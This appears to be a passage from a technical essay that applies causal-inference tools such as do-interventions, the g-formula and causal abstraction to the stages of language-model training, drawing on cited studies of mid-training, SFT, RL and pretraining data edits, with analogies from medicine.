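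Simon's method finds the causal order by solving the equations one at a time. The inflow gives us the outflow, the outflow and the drain size give us the pressure, and the pressure and gravity give us the depth. Depth comes last in this order, but holding it constant still affects the variables before it. If we hold it at 0.4 with a hose that adds or removes water, the pressure falls to 4 and so does the outflow. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, therefore call "the causal graph", Iwasaki and Simon's name for the resulting graph, a misnomer.

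The settled equations get some interventions right. If we halve gravity, for example, they correctly predict that the depth will double to 1.8 and that pressure and outflow will not change.

Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, asks whether it matters if we intervene on a model before or after it settles. In the bathtub example, it does. If we fix the depth in the dynamic model and then let the water settle, the outflow is 4. If we let the model settle first and then fix the depth in the ordered equations, the outflow is 6. Dash takes this as a reason to distrust causal reasoning with equilibrium models. Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, disagrees, arguing that one model is right when we fix a variable and another when we let it vary, and that neither is better in general. Weinberger's view is reasonable as long as the person using a model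 knows which of the two it is.

Some settled systems cause a further problem because their final state depends on where they started. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, study a reaction in which an enzyme binds to a substance, converts it into a product and comes free again. The total amount of enzyme, free and bound, never changes, so the final concentrations depend on the initial ones. They prove that no SCM whose variables are the four final concentrations can fully represent this. To predict what happens when we hold three of the concentrations fixed, the SCM needs one particular equation for the fourth. The four equations obtained this way do not contain the starting amounts, and together they allow many solutions, so they do not determine which one the reaction will reach.

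### Which objections apply to training

A developer can save a checkpoint, stop, and start the next stage from that file or any other in the same format. Unlike a sealed bomb, a pipeline therefore lets the developer set θ_k to any chosen value by copying in another file. Each stage also has its own data, settings and seed, unlike the toast rack. If the RL program and its settings stay the same, the program will process a given file the same way regardless of what produced it, apart from randomness and timing. Modularity is in doubt mainly where people retune one stage because they changed another.

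The toaster is a better comparison for the skills of a single model. Instella's RL stage improved instruction following but made maths worse. The same updates to the same weights had both effects, and there was no separate control for maths. The carburettor resembles what the stages share. All of Instella's stages train one network with one set of sub-networks, so doubling the number of sub-networks changes all of F₁ to F₆ at once.

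Random by-products matter less. Two test scores may rise and fall together across repeated runs with the same data and settings, but the checkpoint is a common cause that accounts for the correlation. Steel's objection matters to somebody who has records of several hundred models and wants to infer from correlations alone which stage affected what, but a developer who can rerun the stages does not need the Markov condition to find out.

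The enzyme problem does not arise as long as the equation for each stage, including any stage run to convergence, keeps the starting checkpoint. The bathtub problem does not arise in a simple chain of stages, because a chain has no feedback, but developers can easily add feedback. Suppose the score follows the equation for the fine-tuned base models without its noise term, S = 3B + N, and the developer adjusts the amount of data, N, until the score reaches a target of 10. A base of strength 1 then gets N = 7, and a base of strength 2 gets N = 4. Every model in the records scores 10 however much data it got, so the data seem to have no effect on the score. But if the developer drops the rule and gives the weaker base only 4 units, it scores 7, not the 10 predicted by the settled equations, S = 10 and N = 10 − 3B. Those equations are still right for a developer who intends to keep the rule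 and wants to know how much data the next base model will need.

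## Writing a training stage as an intervention

The phrase "the effect of RLHF" mentions one thing that a developer did and leaves out what they would have done instead. They might have released the SFT checkpoint as it was, run DPO on the same preferences, or run RLHF with another reward model, and the effect differs in each case. To define it we need two versions of the pipeline, a measure of the result, and a list of what stays the same. With the training equations θ_k = F_k(θ_{k−1}, D_k, h_k, U_k) and Y = g(θ_K), the effect is then

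E[Y | do(first version)] − E[Y | do(second version)],

where E averages over the random inputs U.

### Interventions on a single stage

| Change to stage k | Do-expression | What stays fixed | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data | do(D_k = d′) | Settings of stage k; other stages | Trained on the old data, d |
| New objective or settings | do(h_k = h′) | Data of stage k; other stages | Trained with the old settings, h |
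| No stage k | do(F_k = identity), so that θ_k = θ_{k−1} | Other stages | Went through stage k |
| New procedure | do(F_k = G) | Data of stage k, and any settings that G shares with F_k; other stages | Trained with the old F_k |
| New weights | do(θ_k = w) | Later stages | Has weights w₀ at that point |

"Other stages" here means their procedures, data and settings. The later checkpoints will usually change, because each stage now starts from a different file.

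In their study of mid-training, Liu and colleagues mixed code into the web text and compared the resulting model with one trained on the same number of tokens of web text alone. After SFT on Python code, the loss of their 1-billion-parameter model was 1.888 with the code and 2.174 without it. The difference of 0.286 is the effect of replacing some of the web text with code. A comparison with a model that had stopped training earlier would also have included any benefit from training for longer.

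Changing β in RL is a change of settings. In the hypothetical example, RL with β = 0.5 improved the policy from 10% to 45% correct answers. With β = 1 it would reach only 23%, so the effect of do(β = 0.5) compared with do(β = 1) is 22 percentage points. Whether a change counts as new settings or a new procedure depends partly on how much we include in h_k. Replacing one mid-training run with the average of three is more naturally a change of F_k. It is also a soft intervention, since the new checkpoint still depends on the previous one.

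An intervention that skips a training stage must specify what happens to the compute that stage would have used. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training, with the same total compute. The model without mid-training got more RL instead, so this compares the full pipeline with a joint intervention, do(F_2 = identity, h_3 = longer RL). If the extra RL helped at all, adding mid-training before an unchanged RL stage would have had a larger effect. The untreated condition is easier to define for liver transplants. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that transplanted livers vary in quality, while there is only one version of going without a transplant.

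When we set the weights directly, nothing earlier in the pipeline affects what comes after. Some epidemiologists think we can't estimate the effect of something like obesity without a well-defined intervention that would change it. *Authors’ Reply to* VanderWeele and other critics defends a broader view, answering that Pearl and Woodward let us set a variable to any logically possible value. This dispute matters little for weights, because a developer can write any numbers into the file. But the result only compares one file with another. We can use it to learn about the stage that produced a file only if that file is typical of what the stage produces.

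### Many versions of one stage

The table leaves out "Do SFT" because it specifies neither the data nor the settings. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical treatments. They usually assume consistency, which means that people who had a treatment have the same outcome they would have had if assigned it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start will stop within three months, and some will supplement or use a bottle, so getting every mother to start may not produce the infant weights seen among mothers who chose to. *Implementing TMLE in the presence of a continuous outcome* requires a treatment to be unambiguous about dosage and length. The obvious counterparts in training are the learning rate and the number of steps.

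Suppose SFT raises a score by 6 points at a low learning rate and lowers it by 2 at a high one. A lab that uses the low rate in three quarters of its runs will find an average gain of 4 points, while a lab that uses it in one quarter will find no gain. Both results are correct, but each depends on that lab's mix of learning rates, so the other lab can't use it.

A description of a real training stage, such as "mid-train on 80% code", can also be incomplete because it omits when the stage begins. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, mid-training on 80% code gave the best results on code when it began about 12 billion tokens into pretraining. When it began at 105 billion tokens, 80% code did substantially worse than 10%.

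Names can also misidentify the training method. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes experiments that made a Llama model more or less repetitive. Some of the scripts had "RL" in their names but ran DPO, so someone who relied on the file names would have attributed DPO's effects to RL.

We can't list every detail of a training run, but according to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, consistency allows for different versions of an exposure as long as the variation makes no meaningful difference to its effect. For example, it probably doesn't matter which building the computers were in. If the differences between versions do matter, we can define the treatment as a random draw from a stated list of versions, or as a rule for choosing one. Liu and colleagues used such a rule when they searched for good SFT settings separately for each checkpoint. The search was the same for each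 checkpoint but the settings could differ, so part of an effect could come from one model getting better settings. Their comparison works for predicting what happens when developers tune their runs, but is less suited to finding out how mid-training affects the results of a fixed SFT stage.

### The random seed

Repeated training runs produce different models even when the data and settings are fixed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a training run as a draw from a distribution over models, and the effect of changing the data as a change in that distribution. One can summarise the change by the difference in means, the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far we have to move the outcomes in one distribution to turn it into the other. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one training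 example shifted the average prediction most, while removing a different example shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A developer who can do only one run should probably worry about changes in this variation as well as in the average.

The seed affects some measurements more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change of data or recipe in the study. The length of the model's reasoning varied little, from 132 to 152 words.

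Two studies tested a short extra stage before pretraining, on artificial strings such as matched brackets, and got different results. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), the same setup often helped in some of its three runs and did harm in others. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the gains at 3 billion parameters were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The studies used different models and measures, so both can be right. Three runs may also be too few to catch a rare failure. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes, and finds that training was mostly consistent, with a few outliers.

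We also have to decide which seeds to redraw. Somebody who already has a base model and wants to know what SFT will do to it should keep θ_{k−1} fixed and redraw only U_k and the later seeds. To make a claim about a recipe that other people will run from scratch, we have to redraw the earlier seeds too, because the effect may depend on which base model they get.

*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* notes that a person can receive only one treatment at a time, so we generally cannot observe individual causal effects. We can copy a checkpoint and train it both ways, but to observe an individual effect, the two runs would have to share all their random inputs, and fixing the seed may not achieve this. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated the same stretch of pretraining from the same state, on the same data in the same order, and still got different results.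 They attribute the differences to noise from spreading the work across many processors. If runs score 40 or 60 with equal probability under each of two recipes, we cannot learn from separate runs whether switching recipes would change nothing for any run or move every run by 20 points.

### Editing one batch of pretraining data

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, wrote do-expressions for properties of training data but considered retraining impractical. One of their questions was whether a model fills in a person's birthplace with whichever place appears most often alongside the person's name. To answer it from existing models, they drew a causal graph and used the back-door formula,

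P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z),

which compares cases that have the same values of the confounders Z and then averages over those values. They found that such co-occurrences did affect the predictions of the 32 models they examined. The conclusion depends on the graph, which they constructed themselves by discussing it until they agreed.

Nadkarni and Elazar's team later did the retraining. They treat pretraining as a series of batches, with a checkpoint saved after each. An experimenter picks test questions, finds documents in batch t that seem relevant to them, edits or replaces those documents, and retrains from checkpoint t−1. The intervention is do(D_t = d′), given the checkpoint and its optimiser state, the running record of past updates that helps determine the next one. The learning-rate schedule and the order of the other documents stay the same. The comparison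 model is trained on the original batch again from the same starting point.

They tried this on two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, in three case studies.

The first experiment was about simple facts, such as which city is the capital of France. Replacing the documents in the latest batch that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which were 0.5% to 4.7% of the batch, lowered accuracy on facts the model had just learned. Accuracy still stayed 31 to 67 points above that of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either one prevented the learning completely, but this meant changing 17% to 44% of the batch. Moving relevant documents into an earlier batch made the model learn more of the facts early, but not all. Other facts were barely affected in either direction.

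In the second, they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. This made the models less likely to interpret pronouns according to the stereotype, especially the smaller one.

The third used general-knowledge and science questions. Here they ranked documents with BM25, a search method that matches words, and DPR, one that uses a neural network to match meanings, then replaced the highest-ranked documents. The table gives the percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs, on questions the model had just learned.

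| Model | Test | Original batch | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| 1B | OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| 1B | SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| 7B | MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| 7B | OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| 7B | SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |

The column for the original batch shows why the edited runs have to be compared with a retrained model. The experimenters had picked these questions because the original model answered them correctly at that checkpoint, so its accuracy on them was 100%. Retraining on unchanged data lowered accuracy to between 78% and 90%. If they had compared the edited runs with the original model, they would have counted this loss of 10 to 22 points as an effect of the edits.

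All these effects are on the checkpoint at the end of the edited batch, after 150 or 500 training steps. To find the effect on the finished model, one would have to run the rest of pretraining, during which the model might learn the missing facts from later documents.

### Having a property and being made to have it

Suppose nobody edits anything, and we simply collect datasets that happen to contain few examples of some task. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, show how this can go wrong. They generate text with probabilistic automata. Such an automaton moves at random between a number of states, writes a symbol at each move, and eventually stops. Each state or symbol is a small task for a language model to learn. Their causal graph is

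A → D → L → M, with another arrow A → M.

A is the automaton, D is the dataset it generates, L is the model trained on D, and M is the model's error on the chosen state or symbol, measured as a KL divergence from the automaton's true probabilities. The extra arrow runs from A to M because computing the error requires those probabilities.

If we select from a large collection only the datasets in which a symbol occurs exactly N times, we learn about P(M | D has N occurrences), and automata that tend to produce N occurrences will be over-represented. To learn about P(M | do(D has N occurrences)), we instead draw the automaton as usual and then make it generate a dataset with N occurrences. Generating datasets until one has the right count would usually take far too long, so Snæbjarnarson and colleagues devised an algorithm that first draws the number of occurrences for each string. It then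 generates the string symbol by symbol, weighting every move by the probability that the rest of the string will contain the occurrences still needed.

With automata of 50 states and 10 symbols, the two methods gave opposite trends at low counts. When the experimenters imposed the count, the error on a symbol fell as the number of occurrences grew. Among datasets that happened to have a given count, the error rose until about 250 occurrences and then fell. The automata that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn, so scarce data looked helpful. Similar gaps appeared when the experimenters kept the layout of a 40-state automaton fixed and varied only its probabilities.

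Imposing a count can also change other properties of the data. If 500 strings have to visit a state more often, many of them will probably be longer, so "make the dataset have N occurrences" is a treatment with several versions. The algorithm picks the version that the automaton would have produced if the count had come out at N by chance. In one of the experiments, ten models of each type were trained on every dataset and only the best was kept, so the measured effect is on the best of ten runs, which may differ from the effect on the average run.

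### Swapping two stages

Suppose a pipeline runs SFT and then RL, and we want to know what would happen if the order were reversed. In the pipeline's graph, the SFT checkpoint is a cause of the RL checkpoint. An intervention on the SFT checkpoint can replace the equation that produces it, but does not change the equation for the RL checkpoint. If the new equation took the RL checkpoint as input, each checkpoint would be a cause of the other, and neither stage could start.

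The solution is to number the places in the pipeline and let each one hold any stage. Let O_k be the operator in slot k, meaning a training procedure with its data and settings already filled in. The equations are

θ_k = O_k(θ_{k−1}, U_k),

and the value of O_k can be SFT, RL or the identity, which does nothing. The arrows always run from one slot to the next, whatever the slots contain. The effect of the order is then

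E[Y | do(O_1 = SFT, O_2 = RL)] − E[Y | do(O_1 = RL, O_2 = SFT)].

To reverse the order of the two steps, we have to change both slots. The arithmetic pipeline adds 1 to 3 and then doubles the result. If we set only the first slot to doubling, the pipeline doubles twice and returns 12. If we also set the second slot to adding 1, it returns 7, as intended.

This notation also makes it easy to see which questions an experiment can answer. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* uses six pipelines for each behaviour it covers, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B. "Up" means training towards the behaviour, such as sycophancy, and "down" means training away from it. The preference stage is DPO.

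| Pipeline | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-up | SFT, up | Identity |
| SFT-down | SFT, down | Identity |
| Reward-up | Identity | DPO, up |
| Reward-down | Identity | DPO, down |
| SFT+Reward-up | SFT, up | DPO, up |
| SFT+Reward-down | SFT, down | DPO, down |

The three "up" pipelines, together with the untrained starting model, supply all four terms of the interaction contrast, and so do the three "down" pipelines. But DPO never comes before SFT, so the experiment doesn't test whether the order matters. It also doesn't test what happens when the two stages train the model in opposite directions.

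Swapping two stages can also be ambiguous. Developers often use a much lower learning rate in later stages, as the Instella team did for RL. If SFT and RL change places, each learning rate could move with its stage or stay in its original position, and these are different interventions. I would move the settings with the stage by default, since that changes only the order, but a developer who lowers the rate over time on principle may want to keep the rates in their original positions.

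### When later stages respond to earlier ones

So far we have treated the data and settings of later stages as fixed, but in practice developers look at a checkpoint before they decide what to do with it. For example, the pipeline in *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) builds its SFT data by filtering the model's own answers, and it can set the learning rate automatically from the size of the resulting dataset. Changing the starting model may therefore change both the data and the learning rate.

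The total effect of an early stage includes such responses. A controlled direct effect leaves them out by fixing the later data or settings at a stated value. We would not want to fix a later checkpoint, because in a simple chain this blocks everything the early stage does, making the direct effect zero. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* stresses the need to define the variable being fixed and state its level. In its example, the variable is the amount of physical activity patients do after either rehabilitation or advice.

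Here is an invented case. After mid-training, 80% of models pass a coding test, and without mid-training only 40% do. Some models then get extra SFT. The average final scores depend only on the test result and the extra SFT:

| Coding test | No extra SFT | Extra SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70 | 74 |
| Failed | 50 | 60 |

If no model gets extra SFT, the average is 66 with mid-training (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50) and 58 without, so mid-training adds 8 points. If every model gets extra SFT, mid-training adds 5.6 points. Both are controlled direct effects. If the developers give extra SFT only to models that fail the test, the averages are 68 and 64, so the total effect is 4 points. The total effect is smaller because more of the models without mid-training get extra SFT.

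The same structure occurs in medicine when a doctor prescribes a drug, looks at the patient's blood test, and chooses the next drug partly from the result. The first drug affects the test result, which in turn affects the choice of the second. In the 1980s James Robins showed that the usual ways of analysing records fail in this situation. In the training example, models with extra SFT score worse than models without it because they are the ones that failed the test. The usual remedy is to compare only models with the same test result, but this makes mid-training appear to do nothing, since it works entirely by helping models pass.

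Robins's g-formula avoids both errors. Let X be the choice about mid-training, R the test result and Z the choice about extra SFT. Then

E[Y | do(X = x, Z = z)] = Σ_r P(R = r | X = x) · E[Y | X = x, R = r, Z = z].

We use the test result to estimate the effect of extra SFT, then average over the test results that mid-training would produce. This gave the averages of 66 and 58. To estimate them from records alone, we would need some models that failed the test but got no extra SFT, and there are none if developers always follow their rule. The records must also include everything that influenced both the developers' choices and the final score.

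RL has this kind of feedback inside a single stage, because the model writes the answers that it then learns from. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways to measure the effect of one piece of experience. Both start by reducing its weight in the update. In a replay, we then train on the same later data as before, while in a recollection, the altered learner gathers new data. The effect under recollection equals the average effect under replay plus a correction for the change in the data the learner sees later. Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. In general, we can't work out the effect under recollection even if we know the replay result for every possible sequence of later data.

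The same reversal could happen between stages. Suppose better mid-training raises a checkpoint's score from 50 to 60. RL on prompts chosen for the old checkpoint used to add 20 points but now adds only 8, because the new checkpoint already solves most of them. The better mid-training therefore lowers the final score from 70 to 68. If the developers instead choose prompts to suit the new checkpoint, RL adds 16 points and the final score rises to 76.

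The gap between replay and recollection can be small. According to Rege, it shrinks with the square of the learning rate when the learning rate is small and the policy gives no option a probability close to zero. Logs can also be enough if the learner affects later data only through its own choices and we know the probabilities of those choices. We can then reweight each logged sequence by how much more or less likely the altered learner would have been to produce it, provided the original learner had some chance of producing every sequence the altered learner could produce. RL on a fixed list of prompts with a program as the grader meets these conditions. RL in which people read the model's answers and write new prompts in response does not, unless we know how they would have responded to different answers.

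## Weights, benchmark scores and the choice of variables

Suppose a developer replaces the mid-training stage, reruns RL exactly as before and gets a smaller gain. Whether the RL mechanism changed depends on the variables in the causal model. There is a short argument that it can't have changed if the variables are whole checkpoints, but it often has if they are benchmark scores, which are what people usually track.

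### The argument from the code

The argument has three premises:

1. A training stage is a program that takes a checkpoint, data, settings and a random seed, and returns a new checkpoint.
2. The program does not read anything about how the checkpoint came to be.
3. Replacing an earlier stage changes the checkpoint that the program receives, but not the program, its data, its settings or its seed.

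It follows that the later stage is the same function of its inputs after the replacement as before. F_k is then modular by construction.

A checkpoint that holds only the weights may not determine how the next stage ends, because the optimiser can also carry over state from the stage before. Many optimisers move each weight according to a running average of past gradients. A simple one keeps a number v for each weight, updates it to 0.9v + g, where g is the current gradient, and then lowers the weight by the learning rate times the new v. When g is 0, the weight doesn't change if v starts at 0, but it falls by 0.9 times the learning rate if v starts at 1. So two runs with the same starting weights, data, settings and seed can end differently. Resetting v at the start of each stage removes the problem, and so does treating v as part of the checkpoint, as Nadkarni and Elazar's team did when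 they retrained from saved states.

Learning-rate schedules can violate the third premise. It is common practice, according to Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, for mid-training to start from the rate at which pretraining ended and to lower it from there. If a developer keeps the pretraining rate at 3 × 10⁻⁴ to the end, instead of letting it fall to a tenth of that, mid-training will also start at a rate ten times higher. We can regard the final rate as something that pretraining hands over, in which case mid-training still follows the same rule. Or we can fix the starting rate as a number, which is a different intervention and may give a different result. (The same choice comes up when developers retune a later stage to suit a new checkpoint.)

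The tokeniser, which splits text into numbered tokens, limits which replacements make sense. Token 5,000 might be "river" for one base model and a closing bracket for another, so an SFT dataset stored as token numbers would be gibberish to the wrong model. A dataset stored as text avoids this, but the new tokeniser may split the same text into more tokens, and long examples may then be truncated. So the tokeniser must be saved with the checkpoint, and the later program must use it.

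The argument therefore holds if θ_k includes everything that one stage passes to the next and the later settings are fixed numbers or fixed rules.

### How little this guarantees

The obvious objection is that the conclusion is nearly empty, because any function gives the same output for the same input, wherever the input came from. F_5 can be thought of as a table with one row for every possible checkpoint. Modularity means that the table stays the same when mid-training changes, but a new mid-training stage produces a checkpoint whose row nobody has read yet.

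The equation for the fine-tuned base models, S = 3B + N + U_S, was more useful. Someone who had learned its coefficients from weak base models could calculate the score of a strong one. There is no comparably short formula for what RL does to 16 billion weights. If RL raised the scores of five checkpoints by 10 points each and then lowered the score of a sixth by 10, the argument from the code would still hold, since the sixth result would only add another row to the table.

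The guarantee is useful for debugging. If the RL stage is unchanged and its result differs by more than chance, the cause must lie in the new checkpoint, so the developer need not look for a fault in the RL code. Restoring the old checkpoint should also restore the old result, apart from noise. But developers also want rules such as "RL adds about 10 points" that they can apply to checkpoints they have not yet trained. These rules relate one score to another, so the argument from the code does not apply to them.

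### Total cholesterol

Total cholesterol in the blood is a well-known medical example of a summary that failed in this way. Researchers once thought it was an important cause of heart disease, and assigned patients to diets that would raise or lower it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that higher cholesterol led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. The total combines LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk, and HDL cholesterol, which lowers it, and different diets changed them in different proportions.

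Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, put invented numbers on this:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, and the overall rate of heart disease is 48%. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could lower the rate to 10%, if everyone had high HDL and low LDL, or raise it to 80%, if everyone had the reverse. Among people who already have a medium total, the rate is 61%, which reflects the mix of these two types in the population. A randomised trial of one drug would give a single clear answer, but it would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite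 effect on heart disease.

Spirtes and Scheines also describe a case in which total cholesterol is an adequate variable for heart disease. If the probability of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for a low, medium or high total, whichever type of cholesterol is responsible, then "set the total to medium" has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease in the example, because the probability of that disease is 0.9 with high HDL and 0.2 with low HDL. Whether a summary variable is adequate can therefore depend on the outcome.

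### From cholesterol to test scores

The theory of causal abstraction studies when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one. Let τ be the function that turns a checkpoint into its benchmark score. For the next stage to have a stable score-to-score mechanism, we need

τ(θ) = τ(θ′) to imply τ(F(θ, D, h, U)) = τ(F(θ′, D, h, U)),

or at least to imply that the two scores on the right are equal on average over seeds. In words, checkpoints with equal scores must still have equal scores after the next stage. This is a special case of what Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the abstract invariance condition. They point out that people usually take the condition for granted and can rarely verify it.

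A benchmark score is an average, and an average can change in many ways. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) uses the average of two quantities as its example of a variable on which interventions are not well defined. Adding 10 points to the first of two test scores raises their average by 5, but so does adding 10 to the second, or adding 30 to one and subtracting 20 from the other.

Even the score on a single test doesn't show how a model's chance of success varies between problems. Suppose two checkpoints each get 50% on a set of problems. Checkpoint A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while checkpoint B solves every problem half of the time. The idealised RL stage from the earlier hypothetical example multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 7.4. It leaves A at 50%, because A's probabilities are all 0 or 1, but raises B to 88%. The RL operator is the same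 in both cases, so its effect on a model's score can't be determined from the starting score alone.

The two checkpoints do differ in pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With 16 attempts, A still solves half the problems and B solves nearly all.

A bad summary can also make an earlier stage look as if it affected the result directly. In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, two insurance companies sell the same two cheap plans, one with a 90% claim approval rate and the other with 10%. The first company sells the better plan four times as often as the worse one, and the second company does the reverse. Someone who records only that a plan is "cheap" will find approval rates of 74% at the first company and 26% at the second. The company then seems to affect approval directly, although in the detailed model it does so only through the plan. Similarly,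 if we record only a checkpoint's score, the recipe that produced it may help to predict the result of RL, even though the recipe is not an input to RL.

One remedy is to specify how the change in the summary is made. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) requires the variables we merge to "work the same way" only under the interventions we intend to allow. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to state how each high-level intervention is carried out, so total cholesterol may be an acceptable variable for someone who prescribes only a few similar diets. Xia and Bareinboim instead treat a high-level value as a random draw from the low-level values it could stand for. Setting a score to 50% would then mean drawing a checkpoint from those that score 50%, and the result would depend on the distribution we draw from.

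### Better base models that fine-tune worse

Whether this matters for language models depends on how much real checkpoints with similar scores differ. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They used the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs. The base model kept improving with more pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one at 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, and about 2% worse on the science questions of ARC. It was roughly level with the fine-tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

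Checkpoints from a single run also differ in how far the learning rate had fallen when they were saved. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also damaged these predictions more in models that had trained longer. Tuning the learning rate for each checkpoint of the 30-million-parameter models helped, but very long pretraining still eventually hurt performance on the fine-tuning task for two of the six datasets, and the prediction of web text for four.

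Their analysis of a two-layer linear network suggests why. The network learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. If we then add noise of size γ to its weights, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the average loss by at least (2dγ² − σ)σ, where d is the width of the network. Learning a strong feature can therefore lower the loss despite the noise, but learning one weaker than 2dγ² raises it, because the added sensitivity to noise outweighs the improvement in fit.

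The OLMo-1B result shows that a better base model does not always give a better fine-tuned model. Fine-tuned performance could still depend on the base score alone, rising and then falling as the score increases. To show that something else matters, we need checkpoints that have about the same base score but come from different training recipes.

Yano and colleagues provide such a pair. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters at a constant learning rate, then mid-trained each with the rate either constant or falling to zero. They then applied SFT to all of them on the same data, searching for the best learning rate each time. At 1 billion parameters, the two mid-trained checkpoints were 0.1 points apart on average, but after SFT the one with the constant rate was 0.8 points ahead. At 8 billion, the constant-rate checkpoint was 2.1 points behind before SFT and 2.5 points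 ahead afterward. Only two benchmarks were used both before and after SFT, so part of the reversal could come from the change of benchmarks.

The same thing happened without mid-training. At 8 billion parameters, the constant learning rate was 0.8 points behind the best decaying schedule before SFT and 1.1 points ahead afterwards. At 1 billion, it went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 ahead.

Yano and colleagues also measured sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their current values. They used the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Lowering the learning rate made the 1-billion-parameter models two to three times as sharp, and across the schedules sharpness had a correlation of −0.71 with the score after SFT. There were only a few schedules, so the exact figure means little, but the negative correlation fits with the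 sensitivity to noise that Springer and colleagues found. In both studies, how well a base model takes to fine-tuning seems to depend partly on how much a given change to its weights damages it, which its benchmark score does not measure.

### SFT scores and results after RL

The largest study of the step from SFT to RL is *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, by Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025). They trained hundreds of models, varying the SFT data and the number of passes over it, then ran RL with checkable rewards and tested the models on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT accounted for only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Eight passes over the same examples gave better SFT scores than two, but worse results after RL. Training on the shortest examples also raised SFT scores quickly, but RL then improved those models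 less than models trained on a random selection.

In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) modified SFT to skip the examples in each batch on which the model has improved most since SFT began, so that training concentrates on answers to which the model still assigns low probability. They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on each of three coding datasets, using both this method and standard SFT, and then trained all six checkpoints with RL on programming problems, with the same main settings. The table lists the checkpoints in order of their score before RL. Scores are percentages on the MBPP+ benchmark.

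| SFT data | SFT method | pass@1 before RL | pass@16 before RL | pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | TailSFT | 51.4 | 78.8 | 73.5 |
| BigCode | Standard | 53.0 | 74.7 | 69.6 |
| Magicoder | TailSFT | 54.6 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| Magicoder | Standard | 55.4 | 75.3 | 70.5 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | TailSFT | 55.8 | 82.4 | 76.3 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | Standard | 58.3 | 81.2 | 74.7 |

On every dataset, the TailSFT checkpoint had a lower pass@1 than the standard SFT checkpoint before RL and a higher one afterwards. Standard SFT on Magicoder and TailSFT on OpenCodeInstruct were half a point apart before RL and almost 6 points apart after it. Ranking the six checkpoints by pass@16 before RL gives the same order as after RL. For pass@1, the rank correlation is only 0.54, where 1 means the two orders agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

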